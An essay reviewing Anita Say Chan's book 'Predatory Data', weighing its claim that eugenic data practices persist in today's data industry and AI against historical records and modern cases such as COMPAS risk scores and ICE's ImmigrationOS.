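# Anita Say Chan on eugenics in Big Tech's data collection and AI

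## Chan's thesis and the meaning of predatory data

Anita Say Chan is a professor of information sciences and media at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In *Predatory Data*, Chan (2025) argues that companies and governments now continue practices of the eugenics movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries in how they collect data about people and use it to predict and sort them. The University of California Press published the book in January 2025, in print and as a free electronic edition.

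Eugenics was a movement to "improve" a population by controlling who has children, who may immigrate and who receives support. Its followers believed that human worth is inherited. Francis Galton, an English statistician and a cousin of Charles Darwin, named it in 1883. The geneticist Adam Rutherford says in Live Science's *Geneticist Adam Rutherford on how eugenics, 'Darwin's monster', took over the world* that Galton thought biology shaped people much more than their surroundings did, and that he developed statistical techniques to model how societies should look. Eugenics was mainstream science in its day, with supporters across the political spectrum in many countries, as Rumberger and Darnovsky (2024) point out in *Eugenics is Back*. People now tend to associate it with Nazi Germany, but in the United States its supporters helped to bring in immigration quotas and forced sterilization.

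Chan has a doctorate from MIT in the history and anthropology of science and technology. Her earlier book, *Networking Peripheries*, is about technology movements among craftworkers in Peru. In it she attacked what she called the myth of digital universalism, roughly the idea that one digital future, designed in a few innovation centres, will suit everybody. She also founded the Community Data Clinic at Illinois, and the new book discusses similar local data projects.

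Chan's central claim is about eugenicists' working habits as much as their ideas. They had to count, photograph, test and map people before they could call some of them unfit. Chan argues that these habits of recording and predicting continued after eugenics fell into disrepute, and that today's data industry still relies on them. Her publisher advertises a "direct line" from the eugenicists' techniques to big data. Her claim does not depend on whether software engineers today care who has children.

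### What makes data predatory

Chan defines predatory data as "the habitual use of data and research methods" in a way that exploits vulnerable people and "abuses power through datafication and prediction operations" (*Chan Authors New Book Linking Eugenics, Big Tech*, a release from NCSA, the university's supercomputing centre). Datafication means turning people's lives and behaviour into records to count, compare and use for prediction.

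The word "habitual" limits the definition to routine practice, so a single leak or scandal would not qualify. "Research methods" covers an intelligence test or a map of a Chinese neighbourhood as well as a database, which makes the definition broad enough for a book that begins in the nineteenth century. New Books Network's *Anita Say Chan, "Predatory Data"*, the summary of an interview with her, singles out immigrant, feminist and low-income communities among the people subjected to these methods.

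Accounts differ slightly on who gains. In the NCSA release, technology companies target minority populations for profit. In *Digital Eugenics under the Guise of Neutral Data*, a long review in Russian, Belyaev (2026), a philosopher at Lipetsk State Pedagogical University, cites page 10 of the book for the concept and gives the purpose as strengthening power. The definition mentions power but not money. That seems the better choice, since an immigration agency can use its files against people without earning anything from them.

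Predictive systems use records of the past to guess what someone will do or want. Chan, in *An Excerpt from Predatory Data*, describes AI systems that compute the most probable answer from a dataset, usually from what users at large have sought and less often from one person's history. Suppose that 90 of every 100 listeners to a music service have chosen one style. A system that always recommends the most common choice will be right nine times in ten, but it will never recommend what the other ten listeners want. If musicians then write for the measured taste, as Chan reports some feel pushed to do, the number choosing that style may rise to 95 in the next round of data. Much real recommendation software relies heavily on each listener's own history, so the effect will often be weaker than in this example. Chan calls the statistically likely outcomes "probable worlds", and the minority ways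 of life that exist against the odds "improbable worlds".

Chan combines two complaints here that need different remedies. One is that predictions are wrong, and more often about some groups than others. Her example is COMPAS, a program that some American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The other is that even a perfectly accurate prediction can do harm, because it is based on treating an existing hierarchy as the natural guide to the future. Better data might fix the first problem, but it would not fix the second.

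Predatory data also differs from a privacy violation in this respect. A privacy violation occurs when information reaches someone the person never agreed to tell, and consent or secrecy can often remedy it. But officials can gather predatory data openly, with a signature on every form. An American law of 1875 made Chinese women submit photographs and papers to prove their good character before they could enter the country. This harmed them even if their information stayed secret, because they were singled out to prove themselves and could be refused entry if they failed.

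A biased algorithm is a different problem. Engineers can measure how much more often a program misjudges one group, and they can sometimes close the gap by adding missing records or moving a threshold. But even if a program that selects people for deportation erred equally often for every nationality, Chan's objection would still apply, because it concerns the purpose of the sorting and the power of those who do it.

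According to New Books Network, Chan argues that the data used to train AI systems rest on older practices, policies and ways of thinking that already devalued certain people. The fault would therefore exist before anyone chose a use for the software, and Chan rejects the view that the problem is only one of use and that the same software might serve a better purpose. Much of her argument then depends on whether the history is right, so she has more to prove than most critics of algorithms.

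The definition also has a weakness, because "exploits" and "abuses" are judgments, and nobody can apply it without first deciding that a use of data is exploitative. Collecting facts about poor immigrants cannot by itself make data predatory, since the reformers Chan admires did that too. The difference seems to be whether the people in the records have any say over them, and whether the records are used to help or exclude them.

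### How Chan builds the argument

Belyaev calls Chan's method a critical genealogy, which is a history that starts from something people now take for granted and traces the interests and conflicts that produced it. Chan works from archives and from old maps and charts, which she reads as instruments of persuasion. For the present day, she uses press coverage and organisations' reports. Her evidence on COMPAS, for instance, comes from an investigation by journalists. Much of what she adds on current systems is therefore the historical framing, while the findings rely on other people's work.

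The first three chapters cover eugenic data practices. The first is about campaigns against immigrants and the market for eugenic information, and the second is about the design of "streamlined" future cities. The third is about merit, metrics and the idea of a cognitive elite, and includes techno-eugenics, Chan's term for eugenic ideas carried on through technology and by its promoters. Chapters four to six are about people who used data differently, including the residents of Hull House, a settlement house in 1890s Chicago, activists in Argentina who keep a register of murdered women, and people in community projects in Champaign, Illinois. The conclusion presents tactics for what Chan calls data pluralism, many local ways of using data that are accountable to the people the data describes.

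The second half provides a hopeful ending and also matters to the argument. Hull House used surveys and maps at the same time as the eugenicists, but to seek better housing and labour conditions, so the tools did not dictate their use. This helps Chan because it makes eugenic data work look like a choice. It also means that modern data work has more than one origin, which makes it harder to trace back to eugenics alone.

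Reviews of *Predatory Data* have been mostly warm. Midwest Book Review called the book "invaluable", in a notice that booksellers quote in their listings. The research institute Data & Society (2025) hosted a discussion between Chan and two well-known critics of the AI industry, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Belyaev also reviews the book favourably, and thinks nobody had previously set out the link between scientific racism and big data in such detail. But he complains that the story moves quickly from Victorian England to Silicon Valley, and that the connection is not always immediately obvious. He also finds the material mainly Anglo-American and would like to know how predatory data works in undemocratic states. The jumps in time matter more than he allows, because evidence that a practice passed from one period to the other should come from the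 decades in between.

### Three things "persists" could mean

Readers have taken different theses from the book. Publishers Weekly's *Predatory Data* (2024), an early trade review, describes Chan as arguing that today's data economy is "a direct product of the eugenics movement". The sociologist Nick Couldry, in an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Predatory Data*, credits her with presenting eugenics as "the founding moment of modernity's drive to data extraction". The description on the open-access page for *Predatory Data* makes a milder claim of "connections". That word leaves open the main question about the thesis, which is whether the data economy grew out of eugenics or only resembles it.

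Chan's own wording shifts in the same way. Within four pages of a 2025 essay for *The Public Eye*, Political Research Associates' quarterly about the American right, she makes a claim about origins, a comparison and a point about belief. She first writes that the data economy behind the US immigration system "began with these ideas and techniques", meaning eugenic ones. She then says that a government app migrants can use to register to leave the country works "much like" the law of 1875. Near the end she turns to President Trump's remarks about immigrants with "bad genes".

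It helps to keep these apart as descent, resemblance and shared belief. The labels are not Chan's.

Descent means that people handed a practice down. To show it, a historian needs to trace the same form, statute, test or set of files from one office to the next, or find students who learned a method from their teachers and took it into a new industry. The steps in between should be dated. The historian also has to show that the eugenic ancestor made a difference, and that much the same practice would not have come from tax collection, insurance or ordinary policing, which also kept records on people.

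Today's data systems could resemble eugenic ones without any contact between the two periods. The evidence for a resemblance is a comparison of how each system works, what it measures and what happens to people who score badly. This comparison can mislead if it includes only the features that match. A fair comparison would include some systems that nobody considers eugenic, to see whether they match just as well.

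The evidence for shared belief is what a system's makers have said about human worth in speeches, letters or internal documents. This is often the easiest kind of evidence to find and the easiest to overrate. A founder may hold ugly views about heredity that have no effect on the company's software, so there has to be some sign that the belief affected the system's design or use.

In 1913 the psychologist Henry Goddard gave intelligence tests to immigrants at Ellis Island and, by Chan's account in *The Public Eye*, concluded that over 80 percent of those who were not Nordic were "feebleminded". A government might now introduce an admission test marked by software, and that test could be related to Goddard's in different ways. If its designers adapted their questions or cut-off from the old border tests through a documented series of revisions, the new test would descend from them. If the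 designers had never heard of Goddard, but their test treated a low score as a permanent defect and excluded people to protect the quality of the nation, it would closely resemble the old tests without descending from them. The test might also be an entirely new language exam, chosen by a minister who believes that low scorers come from inferior stock. In that case only the old belief would persist. A licensing exam for foreign nurses also ranks people and turns some away, but it involves no such descent, resemblance or belief.

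The readings can also give different answers about real cases. Chan describes the photographic identity system of 1875 as the first of its kind, older than the general use of passports. If she is right, the photograph in a modern passport may well descend from a system for keeping out Chinese women. Yet hardly anyone would call renewing a passport a eugenic act. Descent alone therefore proves little about present harm, and a system with no eugenic ancestry could still function as a eugenic one.

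### How far the word can stretch

Belyaev notes that a conservative-minded critic might accuse Chan of stretching the term "techno-eugenics" too far, since she applies it to a very wide range of things, from biometric surveillance to the antisocial remarks of technology billionaires. He replies that all her examples share a theme, the drive to pick out and strengthen the "best" at the expense of the "superfluous". He considers this drive the core of the eugenic project.

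The reply is better than it may first look, because it requires more than ranking. A driving test ranks people, but it doesn't treat those who fail as surplus. The reply is still far too broad, though. Aristocracies favoured the supposed best at everyone else's expense for centuries without any theory of heredity that Galton would have recognised. English poor relief sorted the deserving from the undeserving long before he was born. A selective university or a brutal employer might sometimes qualify. If all of these count as eugenics, then eugenics persists, but it is hard to imagine a society in which it wouldn't.

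Other writers also use the word "eugenics" broadly. Rumberger and Darnovsky write that eugenics never disappeared and now appears in new forms across very different areas of policy and technology. In *Disabling Intelligences*, a book reviewed in a piece published by the Social Science Research Council, Rua Williams of Purdue University finds eugenic logics behind current AI projects. The broad usage is reasonable because the historical movement was involved in schools, charity and border control as well as sterilization, and a definition that required an explicit reference to breeding would exclude much of what eugenicists did.

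Belyaev's formula leaves out the belief that worth is inherited, or at least fixed in a person from birth, and the aim of changing who makes up the population. With these included, some of Chan's examples fit the definition better than others. Belyaev reports, citing page 86, that she compares Goddard's tests with charities that gather detailed data to select "worthy" recipients. A border test meets the whole definition if low scores are taken as a sign of bad stock. The charities meet part of it, since they control who receives support. But a charity can turn a family away because it expects poor results for its money, without any view of the family's heredity. Unless there is evidence of such a view, calling the charity "eugenic" overstates the case, and "predatory" may be enough.

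Chan also writes in *The Public Eye* that the law of 1875 relied on eugenic arguments about Chinese character, eight years before Galton coined the term "eugenics". Galton had been arguing for the idea since 1865, so this is possible. But hostility to Chinese immigrants in California had many other sources, and calling the law eugenic in origin would need some evidence that its supporters took their arguments from Galton or his readers. Eugenicists may instead have adopted methods that border officials already had.

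## Historical records of eugenic sorting and of social reform

Chan's historical cases run from the 1850s to the 1970s, so the earliest are older than eugenics. According to Belyaev, the book covers 1850s projects that mapped San Francisco's Chinese districts in search of threats to the city's physical, moral and genetic health. Nobody had a concept of genes then, and Galton had not yet published on heredity. The map-makers may have shared fears that eugenicists later took up.

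### Galton's count of eminent men

In 1865, Galton used biographical reference books to count the eminent relatives of eminent men, and found far more than chance would predict. He took this as proof that ability was inherited, though a judge's son in Victorian England also got money, schooling and introductions from his family. According to Chan's essay for Political Research Associates, Galton complained that welfare kept the weak and poor alive to the detriment of "the breed", and thought that people like himself should have the power to monitor and shape the population. No Victorian government adopted his proposal for sorting people.

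Galton developed the mathematics later, in the 1870s and 1880s, by measuring sweet peas and then the heights of parents and children. The children of very tall parents were taller than average but usually shorter than their parents, a pattern he called regression. In 1888 he added correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Belyaev reports that Chan thinks it was no accident that the same man pioneered both eugenics and statistics. Galton did develop these tools to study heredity.

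Programs that predict behaviour from records still use regression, so the historical connection to eugenics is real. But it is weak evidence of harm. Astronomers had been fitting curves to their observations since the early 1800s with a method that modern regression also uses, and running a regression today doesn't commit a doctor to any view about who should have children.

### Photographs of Chinese women

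The Page Act of 1875 banned bringing in forced labourers from Asia, convicts, and women "for the purposes of prostitution". Hijar (2022), in *Chinese Women, Immigration, and the First U.S. Exclusion Law*, points out that officials had trouble recognising forced labourers and convicts but could easily recognise women, so enforcement fell on women. In Hong Kong, American consuls questioned applicants about their morals and families. Walker and Yaudes (2023), in *Page law*, also describe physical examinations and say that poverty became a reason for refusal. Each woman who was approved travelled with her photograph. Officials in San Francisco compared it with her face and questioned her again.

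From 1876 to 1882, the number of Chinese women entering the country fell by 68 percent compared with the previous seven years, according to *The Page Law*, a legal account of the act. Chan writes that in practice the law "consistently denied" Chinese women entry. That slightly overstates its effect for these years, since about a third as many women still entered as before.

Chan also says that the act required the photographs. The law professor Laura Moy, following the historian Anna Pegler-Gordon, says in *Measured as Criminals and Labeled as Tea* that it did not. The officials who administered the law decided that they needed pictures. Moy supports Chan's larger point, describing Chinese Americans as the first people the US government photographed systematically, starting with the women. She also suggests that this practice may have been the precedent for Congress putting photographs on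 Chinese residents' certificates in 1893.

The evidence for a eugenic motive is weaker, because the motives described in two accounts of the Page Act don't depend on Galton's ideas. The National Park Service's *Ulysses S. Grant, Chinese Immigration, and the Page Act of 1875* lists worries about forced labour, falling wages and prostitution, along with racist stereotypes. Abrams, in *Polygamy, Prostitution, and the Federalization of Immigration Law*, adds a diplomatic reason: treaty obligations ruled out an open ban on Chinese immigration, so Congress targeted women it could call prostitutes.

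Still, Abrams finds that the law prevented the birth of Chinese American children, a kind of result that eugenicists later pursued on principle. Moy quotes Senator Sanders of Montana, who said in the 1892 Senate debate on extending Chinese exclusion that the Chinese should not multiply in America but be "diminished to extinction". The resemblance Chan sees to eugenics is therefore fairly close here, but her claim that the act relied on eugenic arguments remains unsupported.

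Lee (2002) argues in *The Chinese Exclusion Example* that two anti-Chinese laws, the Page Law and the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, provided the "legal architecture" of twentieth-century immigration policy. In the early 1900s, the Immigration Bureau also borrowed a system that Alphonse Bertillon had devised for French criminal records and began measuring Chinese people's skulls, limbs and fingers. It stopped in 1907 or 1908 because it had too few staff.

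### The Downieville ledger

John T. Mason, a constable and later justice of the peace in the California mining town of Downieville, kept an album of the area's Chinese residents. It holds 176 photographs dated between 1890 and 1930, according to the Online Archive of California's *Photograph Album of Chinese Men and Women in Sierra County*. Mason wrote a name, age, occupation, address, height and any distinguishing marks beside most of them. He kept adding notes for years about relatives, deaths and departures, marking twenty-one people as dead and eleven as gone to China. One of the eleven, a man of 62, was "told never to come back".

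According to Publishers Weekly, Chan says that these were the first people anyone monitored through data collection, and that this happened because eugenicists in charge of public policy thought the community was "defined by hereditary vices". If that is a fair summary, both claims are doubtful. Officials had already been photographing Chinese women for about fifteen years when Mason began.

The pictures also have a plainer explanation. Most date from 1894, just after Congress had ordered Chinese labourers to carry photographic certificates or face arrest and deportation. Mason's son-in-law, a photographer, came to town that February, and Chinese people from across the county came to him for the photographs they needed to comply. Politicians defended the rule by claiming that Chinese people looked too alike for a written description to identify anyone. This claim was racist, but it concerned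 faces rather than inherited worth.

No law required a local constable to keep his own file for decades afterwards. The historian Erika Lee thinks Mason's album may be an early example of local police taking liberties to watch immigrants. It contains no scores or grades, and people were put in it only because they were Chinese. "Predatory" describes the album well, but calling it eugenic would require evidence of what Mason believed.

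### Madison Grant's maps

Madison Grant, a New York lawyer, was explicit about his eugenics. *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916) divided Europeans into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races, put the Nordics at the top and warned that immigration would swamp them. In Grant's scheme, ancestry alone fixed a person's rank, so he did not need to test anybody. Chan counts eight editions of the book and several translations.

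Belyaev, citing page 130 of Chan's book, says that Grant filled his book with statistical tables and coloured maps, and that members of Congress used the maps to argue for tighter immigration law. That would not show that the maps changed anyone's vote, and politicians had already been restricting immigration for forty years without them.

### Goddard's tests at Ellis Island

Henry Goddard ran the research laboratory at a school for intellectually disabled children in Vineland, New Jersey. In 1913 he tested immigrants to see whether they were "feebleminded", the period's word for people whose intelligence doctors judged too low for them to manage their own affairs. He published the results four years later. *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), a report in the magazine The Survey that the Disability History Museum reproduces, describes how he chose his subjects. Government doctors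 first took everyone they recognised as mentally defective out of the line, and Goddard's staff then removed the "obviously intelligent". The staff chose their subjects from the people who remained, whom they regarded as average immigrants, and tested them through interpreters.

| Group | People chosen | Children under 12, left out | Remaining | Share called feebleminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 35 | 5 | 30 | 83% |
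| Hungarians | 22 | 0 | 22 | 80% |
| Italians | 50 | 2 | 48 | 79% |
| Russians | 45 | 1 | 44 | 87% |

The last three percentages come from a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*. The figure for Jews, 83 percent, is calculated from numbers in The Survey. The magazine describes a group of 30, tested by a psychologist who spoke their language, in which three people scored as normal and two as borderline, leaving 25. It calls them Russians, but only the Jewish group had 30 members after the children were excluded.

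A little over 80 percent of these 144 people scored as feebleminded. According to Chan's essay, Goddard concluded this about non-Nordic immigrants in general, but the study cannot support that conclusion. His staff had excluded the people who seemed most and least able, judging partly by eye, so the rate among those left is not the rate for a whole shipload. The groups were also so small that a different result for one Hungarian would change that group's rate by between four and five percentage points. The study tested no Nordic group or native-born Americans under the same conditions, so it could not show that these immigrants were inferior to either.

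The test was a worse problem than the sample. Goddard used the Binet-Simon scale, which French psychologists had designed for schoolchildren. One item was "What is a horse?", and The Survey treats "To ride on" as a typical feebleminded reply because it would describe a bicycle equally well. It is a sensible answer from a tired farm worker who has just crossed an ocean and is speaking through an interpreter. Goddard thought people exaggerated the difficulty of using interpreters. But four-fifths of a group of ordinary travellers scored below a cutoff meant to identify people who can't look after themselves, and the most likely explanation is that the cutoff was too high.

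Goddard himself seems to have had doubts. He discarded some of the questions and brought the figure down to about 40 percent, hence the magazine's headline. In his 1917 paper he wrote that environment was a more likely cause of the low scores than heredity. This weakens the case for calling the study eugenic, though Goddard was certainly a eugenicist.

Belyaev, citing the book, reports that the finding led to a substantial rise in deportations. Any rise began from a very low level. *US Faces Great Eugenic Problem* (1917), a Journal of Heredity article, reports that 1,247 people were turned away as mentally defective in 1914, roughly one for every thousand of the about 1.2 million immigrants who arrived that year.

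### The immigration acts of 1917 and 1924

Chan writes that Goddard helped to make intelligence tests a requirement under the Immigration Act of 1917, but the act required a literacy test. Immigrants over sixteen had to read a few dozen words in a language of their choice, so passing depended on schooling rather than intelligence. Restrictionists had been campaigning for the measure since the 1890s, long before anyone gave an intelligence test at Ellis Island. Many of them did hope that it would keep out southern and eastern Europeans.

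Mental inspection at the border had a separate history. Moy notes that Congress barred "idiots" and "insane persons" in 1891, and Scientific American's *Challenging the Immigrant* places the Public Health Service's mental tests at Ellis Island in 1915. Goddard may well have influenced how doctors did this work, but both the policy and the testing predated the act of 1917.

Chan also says the biased test data helped secure race-based quotas in the acts of 1917 and 1924, but the 1917 act had no quotas. Congress introduced them in 1921, and in 1924 it cut each nationality's quota to 2 percent of the number living in the United States in 1890, before most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived.

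Scholars disagree about how much intelligence testers contributed to the 1924 law. The psychologist Leon Kamin argued in the 1970s that they helped bring it about. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein, also psychologists, replied in 1983 that Congress had taken almost no notice of the tests, and that testers generally had not thought their findings supported such a law. Herrnstein was a prominent defender of IQ research and so not a neutral judge, but others can check the claim against the public record.

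In 1920, however, the House immigration committee appointed a eugenicist, Harry Laughlin, as its expert adviser, and he testified about the supposed biological quality of different nationalities. Chan's broader claim that eugenic thinking helped shape the 1924 quotas is therefore better supported than her account of Goddard's role in them.

### Sterilization

The sterilization laws fully fit the definition of eugenics. By Chan's account, 15 states passed laws between 1907 and 1917 that allowed the sterilization of convicted criminals and of mentally ill or disabled people in state custody, and more than 30 states eventually carried out such operations. California's doctors sterilized about 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979. Chan describes those sterilized as largely working-class, Latina, Indigenous and Black women in prisons and institutions. Courts or doctors first sorted people on paper,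 classing them as criminal, insane or defective before they were sterilized.

California also provides Chan's best historical evidence that eugenics persisted. Doctors there performed twenty thousand sterilizations over seventy years, continuing long after the Nazis had disgraced eugenics, so Chan does not have to infer continuity from similarities between earlier and later practices. But this evidence concerns medicine and law, and does not by itself show that eugenics persists in today's data industry.

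Chan's essay also proposes that taking rights from immigrants prepared the public to accept harsher treatment of citizens. The dates partly fit this order. Chinese exclusion came a generation before the first sterilization law, but that law came before Goddard's tests, Grant's book and the quotas. In those cases, the treatment of people in institutions could equally have influenced the treatment of immigrants.

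### The Hull-House maps

While Mason was filling his album, reformers in Chicago were also collecting information about immigrants. Jane Addams and Ellen Gates Starr had founded Hull House in 1889 in a poor district where many recent immigrants lived. In 1893 the federal Department of Labor hired one of its residents, Florence Kelley, to direct the Chicago part of an inquiry into city slums. Government agents went door to door with printed forms across about a third of a square mile. Agnes Holbrook and other residents then turned the answers into the coloured maps of *Hull-House Maps and Papers* (1895).

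One map showed where people of 18 nationalities lived, lot by lot. Another used colour to show each family's weekly earnings, from five dollars or less to over twenty. By comparing the two, a reader could see which streets were Italian or Bohemian and how little the families there earned. The accompanying essays, some of them by immigrants, covered sweatshops, child labour and charity.

Belyaev says that the residents turned this material into real reforms, but Illinois restricted child labour and limited women's working hours in 1893, two years before the book came out. Kelley's earlier investigation of sweatshops had helped to win that law, and she became the state's chief factory inspector. The state's highest court struck down the limit on women's hours in 1895. The maps were more an argument for further reform than the cause of the 1893 law.

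Grant and the Hull House residents both coloured maps by nationality. Grant believed that ancestry explained a people's condition, and he wanted to keep out those whose ancestry he considered inferior. The Hull House residents in Chicago mapped wages alongside nationality, which directed attention to employers and landlords, whom a legislature could regulate. Yet a restrictionist could have used the same nationality map to identify streets he considered undesirable. The mapping is therefore less objectionable than the theory of human worth behind it and what officials then do to the people on the map.

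Hull House differs less sharply from the detached outlook of big data than Chan suggests. Federal agents chose the questions, and the families who answered them had little control over a published map of their earnings. Their main protection was the good intentions of the people who held the forms.

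## Evidence from AI and data systems now in use

### COMPAS and its errors

Chan's best-known modern example is COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Her source is *Machine Bias* by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. The reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants police arrested again within two years. They counted any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives error rates for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

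| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share COMPAS had flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those COMPAS flagged, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. It had rated nearly half of the white defendants who did reoffend as low risk, a larger share than among Black defendants who reoffended.

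Northpointe replied that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at about the same rate, as the last row of the table suggests. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova confirmed this for every cutoff from 4 upwards. Chan writes that COMPAS was found to "wrongly overpredict" Black people's likelihood of future crime, which is only one side of the dispute. ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants in every risk category, so by Northpointe's standard the score didn't overpredict for Black defendants.

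COMPAS fails Northpointe's standard when applied to women. Of the women it rated high risk, 47.5 percent reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

ProPublica's data also included too many reoffenders, because the reporters applied the two-year limit properly only to people who did not reoffend. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the overall reoffending rate should have been 36.2 percent instead of 45.1. The first and last rows of the table are therefore too high, but the correction hardly changes the two error rates in the middle.

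### Why the error rates differ

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right because of simple arithmetic. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of those the software flags reoffend, and it misses 40 percent of reoffenders.

In the first group, half the people reoffend, and the software flags 300 of those 500. If these 300 make up 60 percent of everyone flagged, the software flags 500 people in total. It therefore wrongly flags 200 people, or 40 percent of the 500 who do not reoffend.

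In the second group, 30 percent reoffend. The software catches 180 of these 300 people, so it flags 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly. But 700 people in this group do not reoffend, and 120 is only about 17 percent of them.

Chouldechova gives the general formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the software fails to flag. If p differs between two groups and PPV is the same, the groups can't have both the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate. In Broward County both rates differed. More Black defendants scored above the cutoff, which produced more false alarms and fewer misses.

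Unequal error rates are poor evidence of intent, eugenic or otherwise, because a designer with no views about race or heredity would run into the same problem.

Forcing the false alarm rates to match can also make the software worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes doing this by ignoring information that separates high-risk from low-risk Black defendants. With this method, the rates become equal only when the scores for Black defendants are barely better than random. The software would correctly rank a Black defendant who reoffends above one who doesn't 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

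### What an arrest measures

A better objection to COMPAS concerns the records. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, but people commit crimes without being caught, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. The privacy group EPIC warns that scores based on policing and arrest data can embed existing bias.

Suppose 500 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence. Police arrest 400 of them in the first, where they patrol heavily, and 300 in the second. The records will show reoffending rates of 40 and 30 percent. A score that fits those records perfectly will rate the first neighbourhood as riskier, even though people in both reoffend at the same rate. Checking the score against arrests won't reveal the mistake.

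Nobody can tell from the Broward records how much of the gap comes from policing and how much from offending. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that real differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination. A more recent paper, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), offers a statistical test of whether factors beyond the scores contribute to racial gaps in how soon people reoffend.

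This objection fits Chan's argument much better than the error rates do. It explains how software could preserve an old hierarchy without anyone intending it, and moving the cutoff would not fix the problem.

COMPAS scores resemble Goddard's tests in that officials can use a number to take away someone's freedom, but that doesn't make COMPAS eugenic. Eugenicists thought of unfitness as permanent, whereas the best predictor of a higher COMPAS score in ProPublica's analysis was age, which changes. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged defendants.

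It is also doubtful that Northpointe's tool descends from eugenics. A more likely source is the parole table that the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up in 1928 from the records of 3,000 Illinois prisoners. To trace the tool to eugenics, a historian would have to show that eugenics shaped Burgess's method and that Northpointe's designers inherited it.

A score's effect also depends on how officials use it. Chouldechova points out that the federal courts have a similar tool meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may bring someone help. Officials elsewhere could use the same score to justify a longer sentence.

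COMPAS remains in use ten years after the investigation. Wisconsin's supreme court has allowed judges to consult it at sentencing, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2026) describes it as widely used in Wisconsin, California and Florida. An undated list from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs also shows it in use in Michigan, Wyoming and several other states, but has no data for many places.

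California's state agencies told the government in 2025 that they had no high-risk automated systems. In 2026 they admitted to having six, including COMPAS, which the prison department had been using for at least a decade, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*.

### Exam monitoring, smart cities and charity

Chan's other example of wrong predictions is Proctorio, software that watches students through their webcams during online exams. She reports that at her own university it too often flagged students of colour and students with visual impairments as possible cheats. Her source dates from 2021, and she gives no error rates in this passage.

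If the report is right, the software harms students by making them prove that nothing happened. But a camera that handles some faces badly has a technical fault, and the software doesn't rank anyone's worth. Proctorio is an example of algorithmic bias, and it doesn't support any of the three readings of "eugenics persists". Remote exam monitoring has certainly continued, since remote exams at California State University are on the state's new list of high-risk systems.

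Chan draws a more ambitious link between eugenics and smart cities, which use sensors, cameras and software to manage things like traffic, energy and policing. According to Publishers Weekly, she connects the concept to policies that grew out of eugenics at elite universities, and describes eugenics as a project to design "purified" lifestyles for elites. In *Eugenic Design* (2004), the historian Christina Cogdell traced eugenic ideas among American designers of the 1930s, who promised a cleaner future through streamlined products and model cities. This history could support the claim that a style of planning descends from eugenics, but it offers little evidence about traffic sensors, which don't need to sort residents.

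Some city police forecasting systems do sort people. Chicago's police used to calculate the risk of being a victim or offender in a shooting for everyone they had arrested within a four-year period. They dropped the program in 2019, partly because the scores were unreliable. Los Angeles ended a program for tracking "chronic offenders" after a 2019 audit found that almost half of them had no more than one arrest for violent crime.

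The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice also describes software that made 23,631 predictions of where crime would occur in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 were correct. These programs treated people and places as suspect on thin evidence and may fairly be called "predatory". But they only weakly resemble eugenics. The Chicago and Los Angeles scores used arrests, gang membership and similar records, and two departments gave up the practice when it worked badly, which eugenicists were less willing to do.

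The charities that Chan compares with Goddard's tests collect data under the influence of donors who borrow methods from venture capital. Belyaev goes beyond summarizing her example and says that talk of efficiency at companies and foundations often conceals segregation by social class.

A historical connection is plausible, but so far the evidence shows only a partial resemblance. Josephine Shaw Lowell founded New York's Charity Organization Society in 1882 to investigate applicants and coordinate relief. She had also campaigned for an asylum that would keep "feebleminded" women from having children. She therefore promoted both charity records and control over reproduction before most Americans had heard the word "eugenics". But nobody has shown that today's donors learned to track results from Lowell's successors, and investors had their own reasons to measure results.

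### Immigration enforcement

The case in Chan's fall 2025 essay for Political Research Associates has the most serious consequences of these. In February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began a $200 million advertising campaign that told people without legal status to leave the country. Those who stayed faced arrest, deportation and fines of nearly $1,000 a day, while people who registered on a government app, CBP Home, and left "could be allowed to return legally".

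Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also gave Palantir a $30 million contract for a system called ImmigrationOS. Palantir mainly sells software that joins separate databases, though Chan describes it as a facial recognition company. The database software is more relevant to her argument.

According to the Oxford institute, by March 2026 ImmigrationOS was helping officials choose whom to remove first, with priority for "violent criminals" and people who had overstayed visas. It was checking whether people who had agreed to leave had gone, and helping to organise detention and removal. The institute also warns that tools from Palantir and another supplier, Babel Street, can monitor everyone in the United States, including citizens.

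The evidence for merged records is less complete. Chan writes that ImmigrationOS "would integrate" tax filings, Social Security numbers and immigration files into profiles that officials could use to find people. She also cites reports from May 2025 that the administration was discussing a similar database of citizens with Palantir. The Oxford institute confirms the contract and the system's purpose but does not list the agencies whose records it uses. Some sharing was official policy. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give immigration officers taxpayers' addresses on request, and opponents challenged the agreement in court.

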